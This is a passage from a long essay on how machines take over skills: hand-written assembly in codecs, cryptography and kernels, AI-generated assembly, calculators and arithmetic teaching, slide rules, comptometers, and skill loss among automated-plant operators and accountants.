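A good compiler may well find something like this for the simple loop above, but the real loop is more complicated. When the row of known pixels runs out, every pixel beyond it takes the last known value, so the loop has a second exit in the middle, which compilers handle badly. For some blocks the decoder first doubles the resolution of the row above, and the loop then has to move two places at a time. C also allows the output to overlap the input unless the programmer promises otherwise. Writing eight pixels at once could then give a wrong answer, so the compiler must check for overlap or process the pixels one by one. The assembly programmer knows from the AV1 format that the output and input never overlap and that a block is always 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 pixels wide, and can write separate code for each width.

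Martin Storsjö, who wrote the ARM version, measured how many times faster it ran than the C version of the same routine. These are the results for two common ARM processor cores, from the code repository of VideoLAN's *dav1d*:

| Block width in pixels | Cortex-A53 | Cortex-A76 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| 16 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| 32 | 10.6 | 8.3 |
| 64 | 11.0 | 8.7 |

The gain grows with the width because a row of four pixels uses only half of an eight-byte instruction. It also depends on how well the compiler optimised the C. If the compiler did not vectorise the C at all, and vectorisation would make this routine 50% faster, as it did for the whole decoder with Clang, then vectorising it would cut the advantage at width 64 from 11.0 and 8.7 to about 7 and 6.

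A poor baseline can make a gain look enormous. Tom's Hardware's *'The biggest speedup I've seen so far'* reported in 2025 that FFmpeg's programmers had made one operation 100 times faster with assembly, after an earlier report of up to 94 times. A reader who had tried to reproduce the earlier figure commented that it held only against C compiled without optimisation. With a different compiler and normal settings, the reader found that the assembly was less than twice as fast as the same C code. Both figures were also for single functions. If a function takes 1% of a program's running time, making it 100 times faster saves just under 1% of the total.

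Assembly speeds up the decoder as a whole less than it speeds up the routines that benefit most. Prossimo, a project that moves important software into languages that prevent memory errors, ported dav1d to Rust but kept its assembly. The Rust parts still account for almost exactly half of the decoding time, according to Prossimo's *Optimizing rav1d, an AV1 Decoder in Rust*, so even infinitely fast assembly could only double this decoder's speed. In one earlier release of dav1d, the biggest improvement on desktop computers came from a better algorithm for predicting motion, which made decoding 8–12% faster and cut memory use by a quarter, according to Kempf's *A few reminders about dav1d*.

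FFmpeg's optimisation guide forbids intrinsics, which are C functions that each stand for one vector instruction and leave the choice of registers to the compiler. Many other projects use them, but the guide objects that they need "a good optimizing compiler which gcc is not". The guide is old, and compilers have improved since, partly with the specialists' help. LLVM's developers, whose compiler project includes Clang, keep a copy of dav1d in their test suite, with instructions for using it to judge how well a compiler vectorises.

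### Secrets and operating systems

Programmers who write cryptographic code care about how long a program takes as well as what it computes. If a program checks a secret code one character at a time and stops at the first wrong one, someone who times its replies can tell how many characters were right, and so work out the whole code. To prevent this, programmers try to write code that runs the same instructions in the same time whatever the secret is. They cannot fully rely on C for this because the definition of C specifies a program's results but not its running time, so a compiler can translate a program correctly and still make it faster for some secrets than for others.

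In 2024 Antoon Purnal, a researcher at the security company PQShield, found that the Clang compiler could introduce a timing leak into the reference code for Kyber, an encryption method meant to resist quantum computers. At one point the program turns each bit of a secret message into either 0 or 1665. The programmers had avoided writing "if the bit is 1" because such a test can take a different time for each answer. Instead they combined 1665 with a mask, a number whose binary digits are all ones if the secret bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0, so that the program did the same steps in both cases. With some settings, several versions of Clang replaced those steps with a test and a jump. The result was the same, but the timing now depended on the secret, and Purnal recovered a complete key in about ten minutes.

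Cryptographic libraries such as OpenSSL, which protects much of the web's traffic, contain a great deal of assembly. One reason is speed, because processors have special instructions for common ciphers. Another is that no compiler can change the programmer's instructions in ways that make the running time depend on secret data. Assembly doesn't fully guarantee this, since some processors may take a different time over the same instruction depending on the numbers in it. Arm and Intel have added modes that switch off such differences.

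Some operating system tasks cannot be written in standard C, such as switching a processor core from one program to another. The operating system has to save the registers, the small stores that the processor works in, and load the next program's. One register, the stack pointer, holds the address of the memory where the running function keeps its variables and the place it will return to. Standard C has no way to name a particular register, and compiled code depends on the stack pointer staying where it was. On ordinary PCs, Linux makes the switch in a short assembly function. It saves six registers on the old program's stack, changes the stack pointer to the new program's stack, and loads six registers from there, so the function returns in the new program.

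Linux also needs assembly for the first instructions after the machine starts and for when a device interrupts the processor. In total, assembly makes up around 1% of its source code. Few people ever change this code, but every phone and server that runs Linux depends on it.

### Assembly for pleasure

The best-known hobbyists who write assembly language belong to the demoscene, a mostly European community that makes demos, which are programs that play animation and music in real time to show off what a computer can do. It grew out of the groups that removed copy protection from home-computer games in the 1980s and added animated signatures to the copies. Its members still meet at parties where the audience votes on the entries. Finland put the demoscene on its national list of living heritage in 2020. Germany and Poland did the same in 2021, and the Netherlands in 2023. Assembly language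 is only part of the culture these listings recognise, which also includes the parties, music and graphics.

Much of the demoscene has moved on from assembly. *Elevated* (2009), a famous demo that flies over a mountain landscape to music, fits in 4,096 bytes, about the size of 700 words of plain text. Its makers wrote small programs for the graphics card to draw most of the pictures. Assembly still dominates the smallest categories, such as 256 bytes, because a C compiler's standard start-up code alone would exceed the limit. *Memories* (2020) fits a series of animated scenes with music into 256 bytes.

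People who write such programs use facts that a compiler would never count on. An old PC running the DOS operating system can switch its screen to 256 colours with two instructions totalling four bytes. The first puts the number of the screen mode in one half of a register, and the second calls the routine that changes the mode. That routine also reads the other half of the register, which must contain zero. DOS normally leaves a zero there when it starts a program, so the programmer needs no extra bytes to set it.

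Retrocomputing, the hobby of keeping old computers in use, gives people a more practical reason to write assembly. The Commodore 64 has a processor that runs at about one megahertz, with three main 8-bit registers. C compilers exist for it, but they fit the machine poorly because C programs typically need a large stack and arithmetic on larger numbers. People who write new games for it, or for the Nintendo consoles of the same period, often still use assembly for anything that has to run quickly.

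### Do hobbyists become specialists?

FFmpeg has made the most open attempt to turn beginners into specialists. At the end of 2024 its programmers put a free course, *asm-lessons* (2024), online. Readers need to know C, especially pointers, and some basic mathematics. Two months later, Hackaday's *Learn Assembly The FFmpeg Way* (2025) recommended it to the site's electronics hobbyists, on the grounds that most assembly tutorials are boring and decoding video is a job where the skill is useful. By the end of April 2025 about 5,500 people had bookmarked the course on GitHub, and 138 had made their own copy.

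Nobody seems to have counted how many people who took FFmpeg's assembly lessons went on to write code for the project. According to the lessons, high-school students have written assembly for it, and anyone can submit a patch without a degree or an interview. Some volunteers have reached the top of the field. Jason Garrett-Glaser was a student while leading much of the work on x264, which compressed a large part of the internet's video in the following decade. So in video, hobbyists and specialists overlap, and a volunteer project has provided training that an employer might otherwise pay for.

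The demoscene supplied programmers to the games industry. Members of the Swedish group The Silents founded the studio DICE in 1992, and members of the Finnish group Future Crew helped found Remedy in 1995. Compilers soon took over most of the assembly in games. There is less evidence of retro programmers becoming kernel or cryptography engineers. Those fields mostly train their own people, and writing tiny programs doesn't teach someone what makes a cipher secure.

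### Reading without writing

Far more people read assembly than write it. Security analysts read it because attackers don't release their source code. Analysts use disassemblers, which turn a program's machine code back into assembly, and decompilers, which produce approximate C. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to a compression library called xz and found that somebody had hidden a back door in it. The malicious code was already compiled and hidden in the library's test files, so analysts had to work out what it did without the source.

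Performance engineers read assembly to see how the compiler translated their code. Many use Compiler Explorer, a website Matt Godbolt started in 2012 that shows C and the resulting assembly side by side. If a loop is slow, they look for the vector instructions they expected, and if these are missing, they usually change the C and try again. Kyber's timing leak was also visible only in the assembly, because the C looked harmless.

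This partly answers whether people can review code that they could not write themselves. Most performance engineers could not write a good video decoder in assembly, but they can still spot a missing instruction. However, many of them wrote a little assembly at university, and analysts who take apart unfamiliar malware must do much more than spot patterns. We can still only guess how much practice writing code people need in order to read it well, in assembly or any other language.

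### AI that writes assembly

AI is unusually well suited to writing the video assembly that people now write by hand. dav1d's programmers test each routine with a tool called checkasm, which compares the assembly's output and speed with those of a C version. Because the C version defines the correct output exactly, a coding agent can try hundreds of versions without help and keep the fastest correct one.

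Results from 2025 already looked good for routines of this sort. Anjiang Wei and colleagues trained a small language model, with seven billion parameters, to improve the assembly that GCC produces at its highest standard optimisation level. The model's programs passed all their tests 96% of the time and ran 1.47 times as fast as GCC's on average. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to programs and automatic tests select the best. It sped up one heavily tuned routine for graphics processors by 32% by editing the compiler's intermediate code, which engineers rarely touch. Both results came from models well behind current ones.

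In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude write a C compiler from scratch. They produced about 100,000 lines of code for roughly $20,000, and the compiler could build a working copy of Linux. The assembly it generated was slower than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. Its version of the code that starts an ordinary PC took more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows only 32, so Carlini used GCC for that part. This shows how hard it is to write a good general compiler, which has to work for every program. Improving one routine at a time, as codec specialists do, is easier.

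A compiler with a 96% pass rate would be useless, but a specialist can throw away the code that fails. Passing the tests doesn't prove that the rest is correct, though. Jubi Taneja and colleagues at Microsoft Research had a language model vectorise a standard set of loops, then ran a program that tries to prove each new version equivalent to the old one. It could confirm only 38% of the loops. The checker often runs out of time, so some of the others may also have been correct.

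Cryptographers have known for years that tests are not enough, even for code written by people. In 2017 OpenSSL fixed a hand-written multiplication routine that dropped a carried digit for so few inputs that random testing would almost never hit one. To prevent such errors, Amazon's cryptographic library s2n-bignum pairs hand-written assembly with computer-checked proofs that each routine gives the right result for every input. Such a proof is just as good if an AI wrote the routine. If AI can also write the proofs, the specialist's remaining job is to specify exactly what the routine should do and how its timing may vary.

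## Pocket calculators, school arithmetic and the slide rule

People who compare coding agents with compilers usually mention pocket calculators too. Calculators took over two skills within a few years, but only one, using a slide rule, died out. In 1971 children learned to multiply and divide on paper, while engineers used a slide rule, a ruler with a sliding middle strip. In 1972 Hewlett-Packard released the HP-35, a shirt-pocket calculator that could do arithmetic and find square roots, logarithms and sines. It cost $395. Four years later Texas Instruments sold a calculator with many of the same functions for about $25, and by 1978 the best-known slide rule makers had stopped producing them. Children still learn long multiplication, although most adults now carry a calculator in their phone.

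### The dispute over calculators in schools

Teachers disagreed about calculators from the start. *Monograph No. 5* (1977), a collection that maths teachers in Alberta published for their colleagues, contains advice on buying a calculator, a survey of calculator use in British Columbia's secondary schools, and the proceedings of a symposium sponsored by the calculator maker Rockwell International. It also contains a piece by the editorial panel of an American journal, *The Mathematics Teacher*, headed "Computational Skill is Passe". But when the journal surveyed opinion in the mid-1970s, about seven in ten respondents opposed giving every seventh-grader a calculator.

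Supporters of calculators argued that schools spent years drilling children in procedures that a cheap machine performed perfectly. With a calculator, they said, a class could work out the cost of carpet for a room of 3.85 by 4.20 metres instead of one measuring 4 by 5, and a pupil who multiplied badly could still learn when to multiply. Opponents replied that children learn what numbers mean by working with them, so a child who had skipped arithmetic practice would not notice a ridiculous answer and would struggle later with algebra. Some also worried about dead batteries and about families who could not afford the machines.

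Professional bodies mostly sided with the supporters of calculators. In 1980 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, the main association of American maths teachers, recommended calculators at every grade level, and an official inquiry in Britain supported them two years later. But in April 1986 a group of teachers led by John Saxon, a textbook author, picketed the council's annual meeting in Washington to protest against calculators in the early grades.

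### What the experiments found

By then researchers had run dozens of experiments. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* (Roberts, 1980) reviewed 34 studies, from primary school to college. In a typical experiment, according to the review, one or more classes used calculators in their maths lessons, other classes did without, and all the pupils took tests before and after. Pupils who had used calculators did better at computation, especially if they could also use them in the final test, but there was little sign that they understood mathematical concepts better.

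Two larger reviews followed, one in 1986 by Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart, which combined 79 studies from 1969 to 1983, and one in 2003 by Aimee Ellington, which combined 54, most of them newer. Both covered pupils up to the end of secondary school, mainly in the United States. Both were meta-analyses, which convert each study's result to a common scale and average the results. The scale here is the effect size, which is the average score of the calculator group minus that of the group without calculators, divided by the spread of scores within a group (the standard deviation). An effect size of 0 means calculators made no difference. At 0.2, the average pupil in the calculator group would score higher than about 58% of the other group.

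Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, a review for an English education charity, set the two side by side:

| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart (1986) | Ellington (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Computation, no calculators in the test | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Computation, calculators allowed in the test | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Problem solving | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Attitude to mathematics | 0.19 | 0.20 |

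The first row matters most for the dispute because it measures performance without a calculator. Pupils who had used calculators in lessons were slightly better at arithmetic without them in the older studies and no different in the newer ones. The large gains in the second row come partly from the calculator itself, since a pupil who can use one in a multiplication test will get more answers right. Trials of AI in teaching also need a test without the tool, for the same reason. The gap between the two columns may not mean much, because about 40% of Ellington's studies involved graphing calculators, which are mostly used in secondary schools and do far more than arithmetic.

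Pupils in these experiments also had ordinary arithmetic lessons. Hembree and Dessart's conclusion was about calculators used alongside traditional instruction, and most of the newer studies tested pupils as soon as the teaching ended. Hodgen and colleagues note that too few studies tested pupils again later to show whether the effects lasted. The experiments are therefore good evidence that adding calculators to normal teaching does no harm over weeks or months, but they cannot show what happens when a school system gives children less practice for ten years because calculators exist.

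### The exception at age nine or ten

Hembree and Dessart found one grade in which calculators seemed to do harm. In seven studies of fourth-graders, who are nine or ten years old, the effect size for arithmetic done without a calculator was −0.15, meaning the average pupil who had used calculators would have scored higher than about 44% of those who had not. Low-attaining pupils also did slightly worse with calculators (−0.11), but the difference was not statistically significant.

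One explanation is that American children of that age are learning to multiply and divide larger numbers on paper. If a calculator does their practice sums, they may never learn the skill, whereas a 14-year-old already has it. But seven studies are not many, and a reviewer who looks at each grade separately will sometimes find a bad result by chance.

Other kinds of evidence also suggest caution at that age. Hodgen and colleagues report an analysis of TIMSS 2007, a large international test of mathematics and science. In England's Year 5 (the American fourth grade), pupils in countries that did not restrict calculators scored lower than pupils in countries that restricted or banned them. In Year 9, pupils in countries with unrestricted use scored higher than pupils in countries with a ban. A long-running English study found that primary pupils had lower attainment if they had access to calculators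 either rarely or on most days. Neither result proves that calculators were responsible. Countries that ban them may also teach arithmetic differently, and teachers may give calculators to children who are already struggling.

The Calculator-Aware Number project, which began in English primary schools in the 1980s, suggests that the effect of calculators depends a great deal on the teaching. Its pupils always had a calculator to hand, and their teachers did not drill them in the standard written methods. They taught children to calculate in their heads by breaking numbers into convenient parts, and expected them to decide for themselves when a calculator was worth using. Kenneth Ruthven later compared pupils from project schools with pupils from other schools, and found that the project pupils were more fluent in arithmetic, understood it better and used calculators less often. The schools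 had not been assigned at random, so enthusiastic teachers may account for some of the difference. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that having a calculator is enough to make children dependent on it.

Hodgen and colleagues concluded that primary pupils should not use calculators every day and that secondary pupils should have freer access to them. They rated the strength of the evidence on calculators as high.

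### The decline in arithmetic fluency in Canada

Jo-Anne LeFevre, a psychologist at Carleton University in Ottawa, has the best-known evidence that arithmetic did get worse. Over many years she gave students timed paper tests of sums such as 25 + 73 + 16. *Putting Two and Two Together*, a 2014 technical report by LeFevre and four colleagues, describes a decline between 1993 and 2005 in the students' arithmetic fluency, meaning their speed and accuracy on such problems.

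The size of the decline depends on the years and the measure. Carleton University's *Math Fluency Practice* reports that students educated in the 1990s scored 20% lower than those educated in the 1980s. In University Affairs' *Big drop in math skills of entering students*, LeFevre says that students solved an average of 80 problems in the time allowed in 1990 and 60 fifteen years later, a fall of 25%. LeFevre, Douglas and Wylie (2017), in *Declines in Numeracy Skill among University Students*, put the decline at 25–40% over 20 years, but they also write that students in 2010 were about half as fluent as those of the early 1990s on problems such as 127 × 9. The students were 18 to 24 years old and came from a range of degree courses, and the analysis allowed for differences such as sex.

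The students still understood what division means, but when asked for 48 ÷ 6, they recalled the answer from memory only about 40% of the time. Otherwise they subtracted six repeatedly, started from 6 × 6 = 36 and added two more sixes, or guessed. LeFevre and colleagues argue that this matters because working out such facts takes up attention that students need for the harder parts of a problem. Robert Mann, a physicist at the University of Waterloo, told University Affairs that his students used to be strong in technique and weak on concepts, but now tended to see which method a problem needed without being able to carry it out.

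LeFevre and colleagues found that students who reported starting to use a calculator earlier in life were less fluent in arithmetic, but they say only that technology may have contributed to the decline. The students were recalling their own childhoods, and those who got calculators early may have included children who found arithmetic hard.

Many Canadian provinces also rewrote their maths curricula in the late 1990s to cover more geometry, measurement and data. Ontario's curriculum had 50 to 75 specific expectations for each grade, which left less time to practise arithmetic, and it encouraged children to use several strategies for a sum instead of recalling the answer. These reforms came too late for most of the students aged 18 to 24 who were tested in 2005, since they were in primary school between about 1987 and 1999. The reforms could explain more of the drop by 2010. An earlier American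 reform movement, which began around 1989 and also emphasised concepts over drill, fits the dates better, and many observers blame it, according to University Affairs.

The calculator explanation has a similar problem. The students tested in 1993 started school in the late 1970s or early 1980s, when calculators were already cheap. If calculators were to blame, the cause was probably a change in how early and how often children used them, which nobody recorded at the time. Canadian universities also admitted a larger share of young people over those years, so the later students may have been a less select group.

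Results from elsewhere do not isolate one cause. At Trent University, also in Ontario, first-year psychology students averaged 80 correct answers in 1984, 73 in 2004 and 56 a few years later, so most of the fall came long after calculators arrived. In Northern Ireland, which had its own curriculum, students' average score on a broader test of mathematical reasoning fell from 53% in 1992 to 41% in 2002. American children improved at arithmetic in the 1990s, but less than at other mathematics. ASCD's *The Arithmetic Gap* compares two national tests. Nine-year-olds gained 0.06 standard deviations between 1990 and 1999 on the test with more computation, while fourth-graders gained 0.69 between 1990 and 2003 on the other.

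The better-known decline in Canadian maths scores is a separate matter. The international PISA tests measure how well 15-year-olds apply mathematics, and Canada ranked near the top while its students' arithmetic was already slipping. Its results have since fallen a long way. Tramonte and Emery (2026) estimate that, compared with 2009, about 66,000 fewer young Canadians a year are ready to study science, technology, engineering or mathematics after school. Experts interviewed for CP24's *Left to their own devices* (2026) mention several causes, and one expert stresses the move from teacher-led lessons to having children work methods out for themselves. Calculators were not new in 2009, so they are unlikely to explain a fall that began around then.

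### Keeping arithmetic on purpose

Almost no adult now earns a living by doing long division, so the job market would not have preserved the skill. Schools still teach it, and set tests that don't allow calculators, because governments and teachers decided that children should learn it.

In 2011 the government began a review of calculator use in England's primary schools. The Department for Education's *Use of calculators in primary schools to be reviewed* called for more attention to quick recall of number facts, and mentioned that one in five 11-year-olds had missed the expected level in maths that year. In November 2012 Elizabeth Truss, then the education and childcare minister, announced that calculators would be banned from the national tests for 11-year-olds from 2014. She argued that children who relied on them too much missed the grounding they needed in mental and written arithmetic.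 BBC News' *Government bans calculators from primary maths tests* quoted Christine Blower, who led the National Union of Teachers, calling the ban "a retrograde step".

The government's main statistic was weaker than it sounded, because a child who is allowed a calculator may hardly ever use it. According to the press release reprinted in Wired-Gov's *Government bans calculators in tests for 11-year-olds* (2012), 98% of England's ten-year-olds were allowed to use calculators in maths lessons, among the highest figures in the world. In the year the ban took effect, the National Foundation for Educational Research took a maths test designed for use with a calculator and gave it to a large sample of Year 5 pupils without one. *Subtracting calculators from maths tests doesn’t add up* (Stacey, 2014) compared them with pupils of similar ability who had taken the same test with calculators two years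 earlier. The pupils without calculators scored slightly higher on average, and did significantly worse on only two of the 30 questions.

Oliver Stacey took this as a reason to keep calculators in the tests, because the children did not depend on them. But the result also suggests that the ban would do pupils little harm. The choice depends mainly on what people want children to be able to do, and research on calculators cannot settle that.

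England then went further, raising the multiplication tables that children must know from 10 × 10 to 12 × 12 and giving 11-year-olds a separate written paper in arithmetic. Since 2022 schools have also had to give eight- and nine-year-olds an online check of 25 multiplication questions, with six seconds to answer each. The share of pupils who got all 25 right rose from 27% in 2022 to 34% in 2024. Some of that rise probably came from practising for the check, but the government wanted pupils to practise.

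Such decisions can also be reversed. The SAT, which many American universities use for admissions, added a section without calculators in 2016. The digital version that American students have taken since 2024 allows a calculator throughout and has one built in.

Schools are better placed than employers to have people practise skills that machines have taken over, because schools control several hours of a child's day and nobody expects the child to produce anything useful in that time. A nine-year-old can spend a term slowly improving at a task that a machine does instantly. Regulators can require some adults, such as pilots, to practise too, but schools reach almost everyone.

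### How a slide rule multiplies

Nobody made a similar decision about the slide rule, which had been the engineer's everyday tool for generations. It multiplies by adding lengths. Two ordinary rulers can add 3 and 4 if a person puts the zero of one against the 3 of the other and then looks opposite the 4. In the 17th century William Oughtred, an English clergyman and mathematician, did the same with scales on which each number's distance from the left end is its logarithm. The logarithm of a number is the power of ten that gives it. The logarithm of 100 is 2, because 10² = 100, and the logarithm of 2.4 is about 0.380. Multiplying two numbers means adding their logarithms, so for 2.4 × 3.1:

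```
log 2.4 + log 3.1  =  0.380 + 0.491  =  0.871
```

The number whose logarithm is 0.871 is about 7.44, which is also the exact product.

To multiply 2.4 by 3.1 on a slide rule, the user moves the middle strip until its 1 lines up with 2.4 on the fixed scale, finds 3.1 on the strip, and reads the product, 7.44, opposite it on the fixed scale. This works by adding lengths. On a scale 25 centimetres long, 2.4 is 9.5 centimetres from the left end and 3.1 is 12.3 centimetres from it, so the product is 21.8 centimetres along. Marks for 7.43 and 7.44 would be about a seventh of a millimetre apart, which is why slide rules were good for about three digits.

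Now suppose an engineer needs 24 × 310. The logarithms are 1.380 and 2.491, which add up to 3.871. The part after the decimal point is the same as before, and the scale covers only the numbers from 1 to 10, so the engineer sets the same positions and again reads 7.44. The slide rule does not show the 3 before the decimal point, which is the number of times to multiply by ten, so the engineer has to work it out. Since 24 is 2.4 × 10 and 310 is 3.1 × 100, the answer is 7.44 × 1,000, or 7,440. The same setting also works for 0.24 × 0.031, which is 0.00744. Many users estimated the size instead. Since 20 × 300 is 6,000, the answer to 24 × 310 must be 7,440, not 744 or 74,400.

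A structural engineering calculation might have six or seven factors, some very large and some very small, and a slide rule user had to keep track of the powers of ten. *Slide Rule Still Rules* (2004) quotes Miles, a retired professor who taught civil engineering at Purdue University for 40 years. He thought that many people who push calculator buttons don't know what the numbers mean, whereas "on a slide rule you had to analyze where the decimal point went". He was remembering a tool he had taught for much of his career, and I know of no study that measured whether engineers became worse at judging the size of numbers after they gave it up.

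### Who keeps the slide rule

The calculator gave ten digits where the slide rule gave three, placed the decimal point, and could also add and subtract. Once its price fell, engineers had no practical reason to keep using slide rules, and manufacturers stopped making them within about six years. According to Following the Rules' *Years 1970-1979*, the American firm Dietzgen stopped in 1972 and Unique, in England, in 1975. Keuffel & Esser made its last slide rule in July 1976 and immediately gave it to the Smithsonian Institution. Pickett stopped a month later, Faber-Castell by 1977, and two other German makers, Aristo and Nestler, by 1978. At least 800 companies had made slide rules at some time, according to the Mathematical Association of America.

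After calculators replaced slide rules, nobody needed slide rule experts, because calculators never depended on them. Compilers, by contrast, still depend on a few people who know assembly language. The nearest thing to a slide rule still in use is the E6B, a circular version for flight calculations that some student pilots still learn.

The Oughtred Society, founded in 1991, preserves slide rules, encourages collectors and shares information. It had more than 350 active members in 2004. Around the time the society was founded, Walter Shawlee, an avionics engineer in British Columbia, found his old school slide rule in a drawer and became passionate about slide rules. The International Slide Rule Museum lends slide rules to schools, with help from the society's members, because its organisers fear that a future generation will become "numerically illiterate".

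The slide rule has survived in a smaller way than assembly language. A teenager who learns assembly for fun may end up writing code for a video decoder that millions of people use, but slide rule expertise doesn't lead to a job. It is a pleasant hobby that perhaps gives people a better feel for logarithms. Most of the society's activity is about the instruments and their history, and *Slide Rule Still Rules* notes that most enthusiasts would rather collect slide rules than use them.

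### Comptometer operators

Office workers had a faster machine than the slide rule for adding, the comptometer. It had a column of keys for each decimal place. To add 233, the operator pressed 2, 3 and 3 at once in neighbouring columns, and the machine added the number to the total straight away, with no plus or enter key. Pressing the same keys four times gave 4 × 233. Operators subtracted by adding a different number. To take 17 from 50, they added 83, which makes 133, and stopped the 1 from carrying into the hundreds column, which left 33.

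This took training, and in the 1920s comptometer schools turned out more than 20,000 operators a year, according to *The Last Solo Programmers* by Carlos Baquero, a computer scientist at the University of Porto, in Communications of the ACM. He adds that a skilled operator could total a paper list of expenses much faster than anyone can today, because typing numbers on an ordinary keypad is slow. The skill disappeared anyway because people no longer had to key in the figures. A shop's computer now gets each price from a barcode, and a bank's computer already has the figures that a clerk would once have entered.

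Baquero worries that programming by hand could become a curiosity in the same way, although he thinks programmers can avoid this if they choose carefully what to delegate. He also points to old COBOL programs, which still run although few people learn the language. A skill can become rare while systems still depend on it. This did not happen with the comptometer, because an invoice calculated on one needed no operator afterwards.

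### What a rough estimate catches

Calculators almost never get arithmetic wrong, but people sometimes press the wrong keys. Suppose someone wants 48 × 52 but types 520 instead of 52. The calculator shows 24,960. A person who estimates 50 × 50 expects about 2,500 and sees at once that the answer is ten times too big. The estimate requires knowing 5 × 5 and what the zeros mean, but not long multiplication.

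Estimating does not catch smaller slips. Typing 53 instead of 52 gives 2,544, which is also near 2,500. Checking the last digit catches this error, because 8 × 2 is 16 and the answer must end in 6. Neither check helps a person who should have divided, because both checks also use multiplication, and the person has to understand the problem to notice that mistake.

A slide rule forced its users to estimate, or at least to count powers of ten, because it did not show where the decimal point went. Calculator users can skip the estimate, and many do. In 2019 the psychologist Mark LaCour and colleagues had college students use an on-screen calculator programmed to give some wrong answers, which the students often accepted. The Nuffield Foundation's *New review of evidence of what works in maths teaching* suggests teaching pupils to estimate a tricky calculation before working it out accurately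 on the calculator.

In *Arithmetic Proficiency Across Adulthood*, 134 adults aged 20 to 68 found approximate calculation the hardest of the arithmetic tasks they were given. How much they dealt with numbers in their lives predicted their performance across the tasks better than their age did, though people who are good with numbers may also seek them out. In *Approximation processes in arithmetic in old adulthood*, older adults estimated more slowly than young ones but somewhat more accurately. They may have been more accurate because they had grown up without calculators and had done far more sums in their heads.

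## Accountants, endoscopists and pilots under automation

A person who has forgotten long multiplication can rely on a calculator, because calculators almost never fail. Many other machines work well for years and then stop, or go wrong in a way that somebody has to notice. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why the person in charge of such a machine is often badly prepared for these failures. Her paper was mostly about chemical plants and similar industries, with a few examples from aircraft.

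### Watching and taking over

Engineers who automate a plant often regard the human operator as slow and unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they understand well enough, so the operator is left with an odd mix of other tasks, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automatic system requires skills that the operator no longer practises. When a chemical process needs to be hotter, an experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the temperature climbs smoothly to the new level. A beginner overcorrects, and the temperature swings around the target. Someone who used to be good at this but has spent five years watching a computer do it may now perform like the beginner. The job is also harder than usual, because automatic systems tend to fail when something odd is happening in the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand might come in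 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what it was doing, but an emergency doesn't leave time for that.

The operators of the first automated plants had once run the process by hand, and Bainbridge wrote that the new systems were "riding on their skills". She did not expect later operators to have those skills, and she thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute for practice because people soon forget what they have never used.

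Watching an automated system is hard because people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Alarms help, but only while they are working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, since people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check each of the computer's decisions, because the company bought it to make better or faster decisions than they can. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

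Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short part of every shift or, if managers rejected that idea, practise on a simulator. A simulator can only reproduce faults that somebody has thought of, so trainers would also have to teach general ways of solving problems. Operators of the most reliable machines might need the most training, since they get the least practice at handling failures. The argument is persuasive, but Bainbridge did not measure anyone's skill before and after automation.

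### The accountants who lost their software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish IT company that had almost 1,000 employees and handled accounting for its clients. For over a decade its accountants had used a specialised program to keep track of fixed assets, such as machinery, that lose value over the years. In 2015 managers replaced that program and the general accounting system with a single package that did not automate this work.

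The work is fiddly in Finland because a company's accounts and its tax return can treat the same asset differently. If a company writes €20,000 off the value of a machine in its accounts but claims only €15,000 of that against tax, the other €5,000 is kept "on the shelf" to claim in a later year. Someone has to enter it on the right forms and carry it forward, and errors build up over the years until they are hard to trace. The old program did all of this once an accountant had typed in the asset's details.

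The researchers carried out 18 interviews between November 2016 and April 2017. They began with 13 of the firm's accountants and then visited the company that made the old program. Finally, they looked for people who had used both systems and found only three: two accountants and their manager. The main findings come from those three.

One of the accountants had known how to do the calculations by hand and had forgotten. The other had never done this work before the program came, so she had never learned how. Both had trusted the program, with good reason. Its maker kept it up to date with the law, and neither the tax office nor the auditors ever complained about its reports. It even prepared answers to questions that the tax office was likely to ask. The accountants rarely opened its built-in guide to the reasoning behind each step. They went to seminars on changes in tax law but did not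 always get much out of them, because they knew the program would handle the changes.

Nobody noticed the gap in the accountants' knowledge while the old program was running. The accountants could not tell their managers which features the new system needed, because they did not know everything that the old one did. The new package therefore lacked a function that allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax figures to individual assets, which somebody had dismissed as a "luxury feature". Months later the balance sheet did not match, and the accountants discovered that nobody had allocated these differences for two years.

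To recover, they read the regulations and copied the old program's tax form into Excel. They checked their new calculations against the program's past reports, which they could still open. They worked through hard cases together and wrote manuals for newcomers. The firm sent them on courses at the chamber of commerce and paid the old program's maker for advice on the most difficult problems. One accountant now spent most of her time on fixed assets, which had been a sideline, and disliked the change. The manager was frustrated too, but he thought his staff now understood the work better and might notice a wrong number sooner. He still expected the trade to automate more, because its profit margins are thin.

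In *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), a *Nature* news article, Mariana Lenharo reports that a group of accountants had forgotten several routine tasks. But only one of the two accountants in the study clearly forgot anything. The evidence is limited to three people's recollections, and nobody tested the accountants' skills. The study is better evidence that a gap in skill can stay hidden for as long as the machine works. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a fuller account of the case, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and three colleagues argue that workers and managers may both fail to see the gap.

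### Colonoscopies on days without AI

There is more data on doctors who examine the bowel with a flexible camera. They look mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer and that they can remove on the spot. The usual measure of their skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems now mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. In 20 randomised trials, these systems raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points on average.

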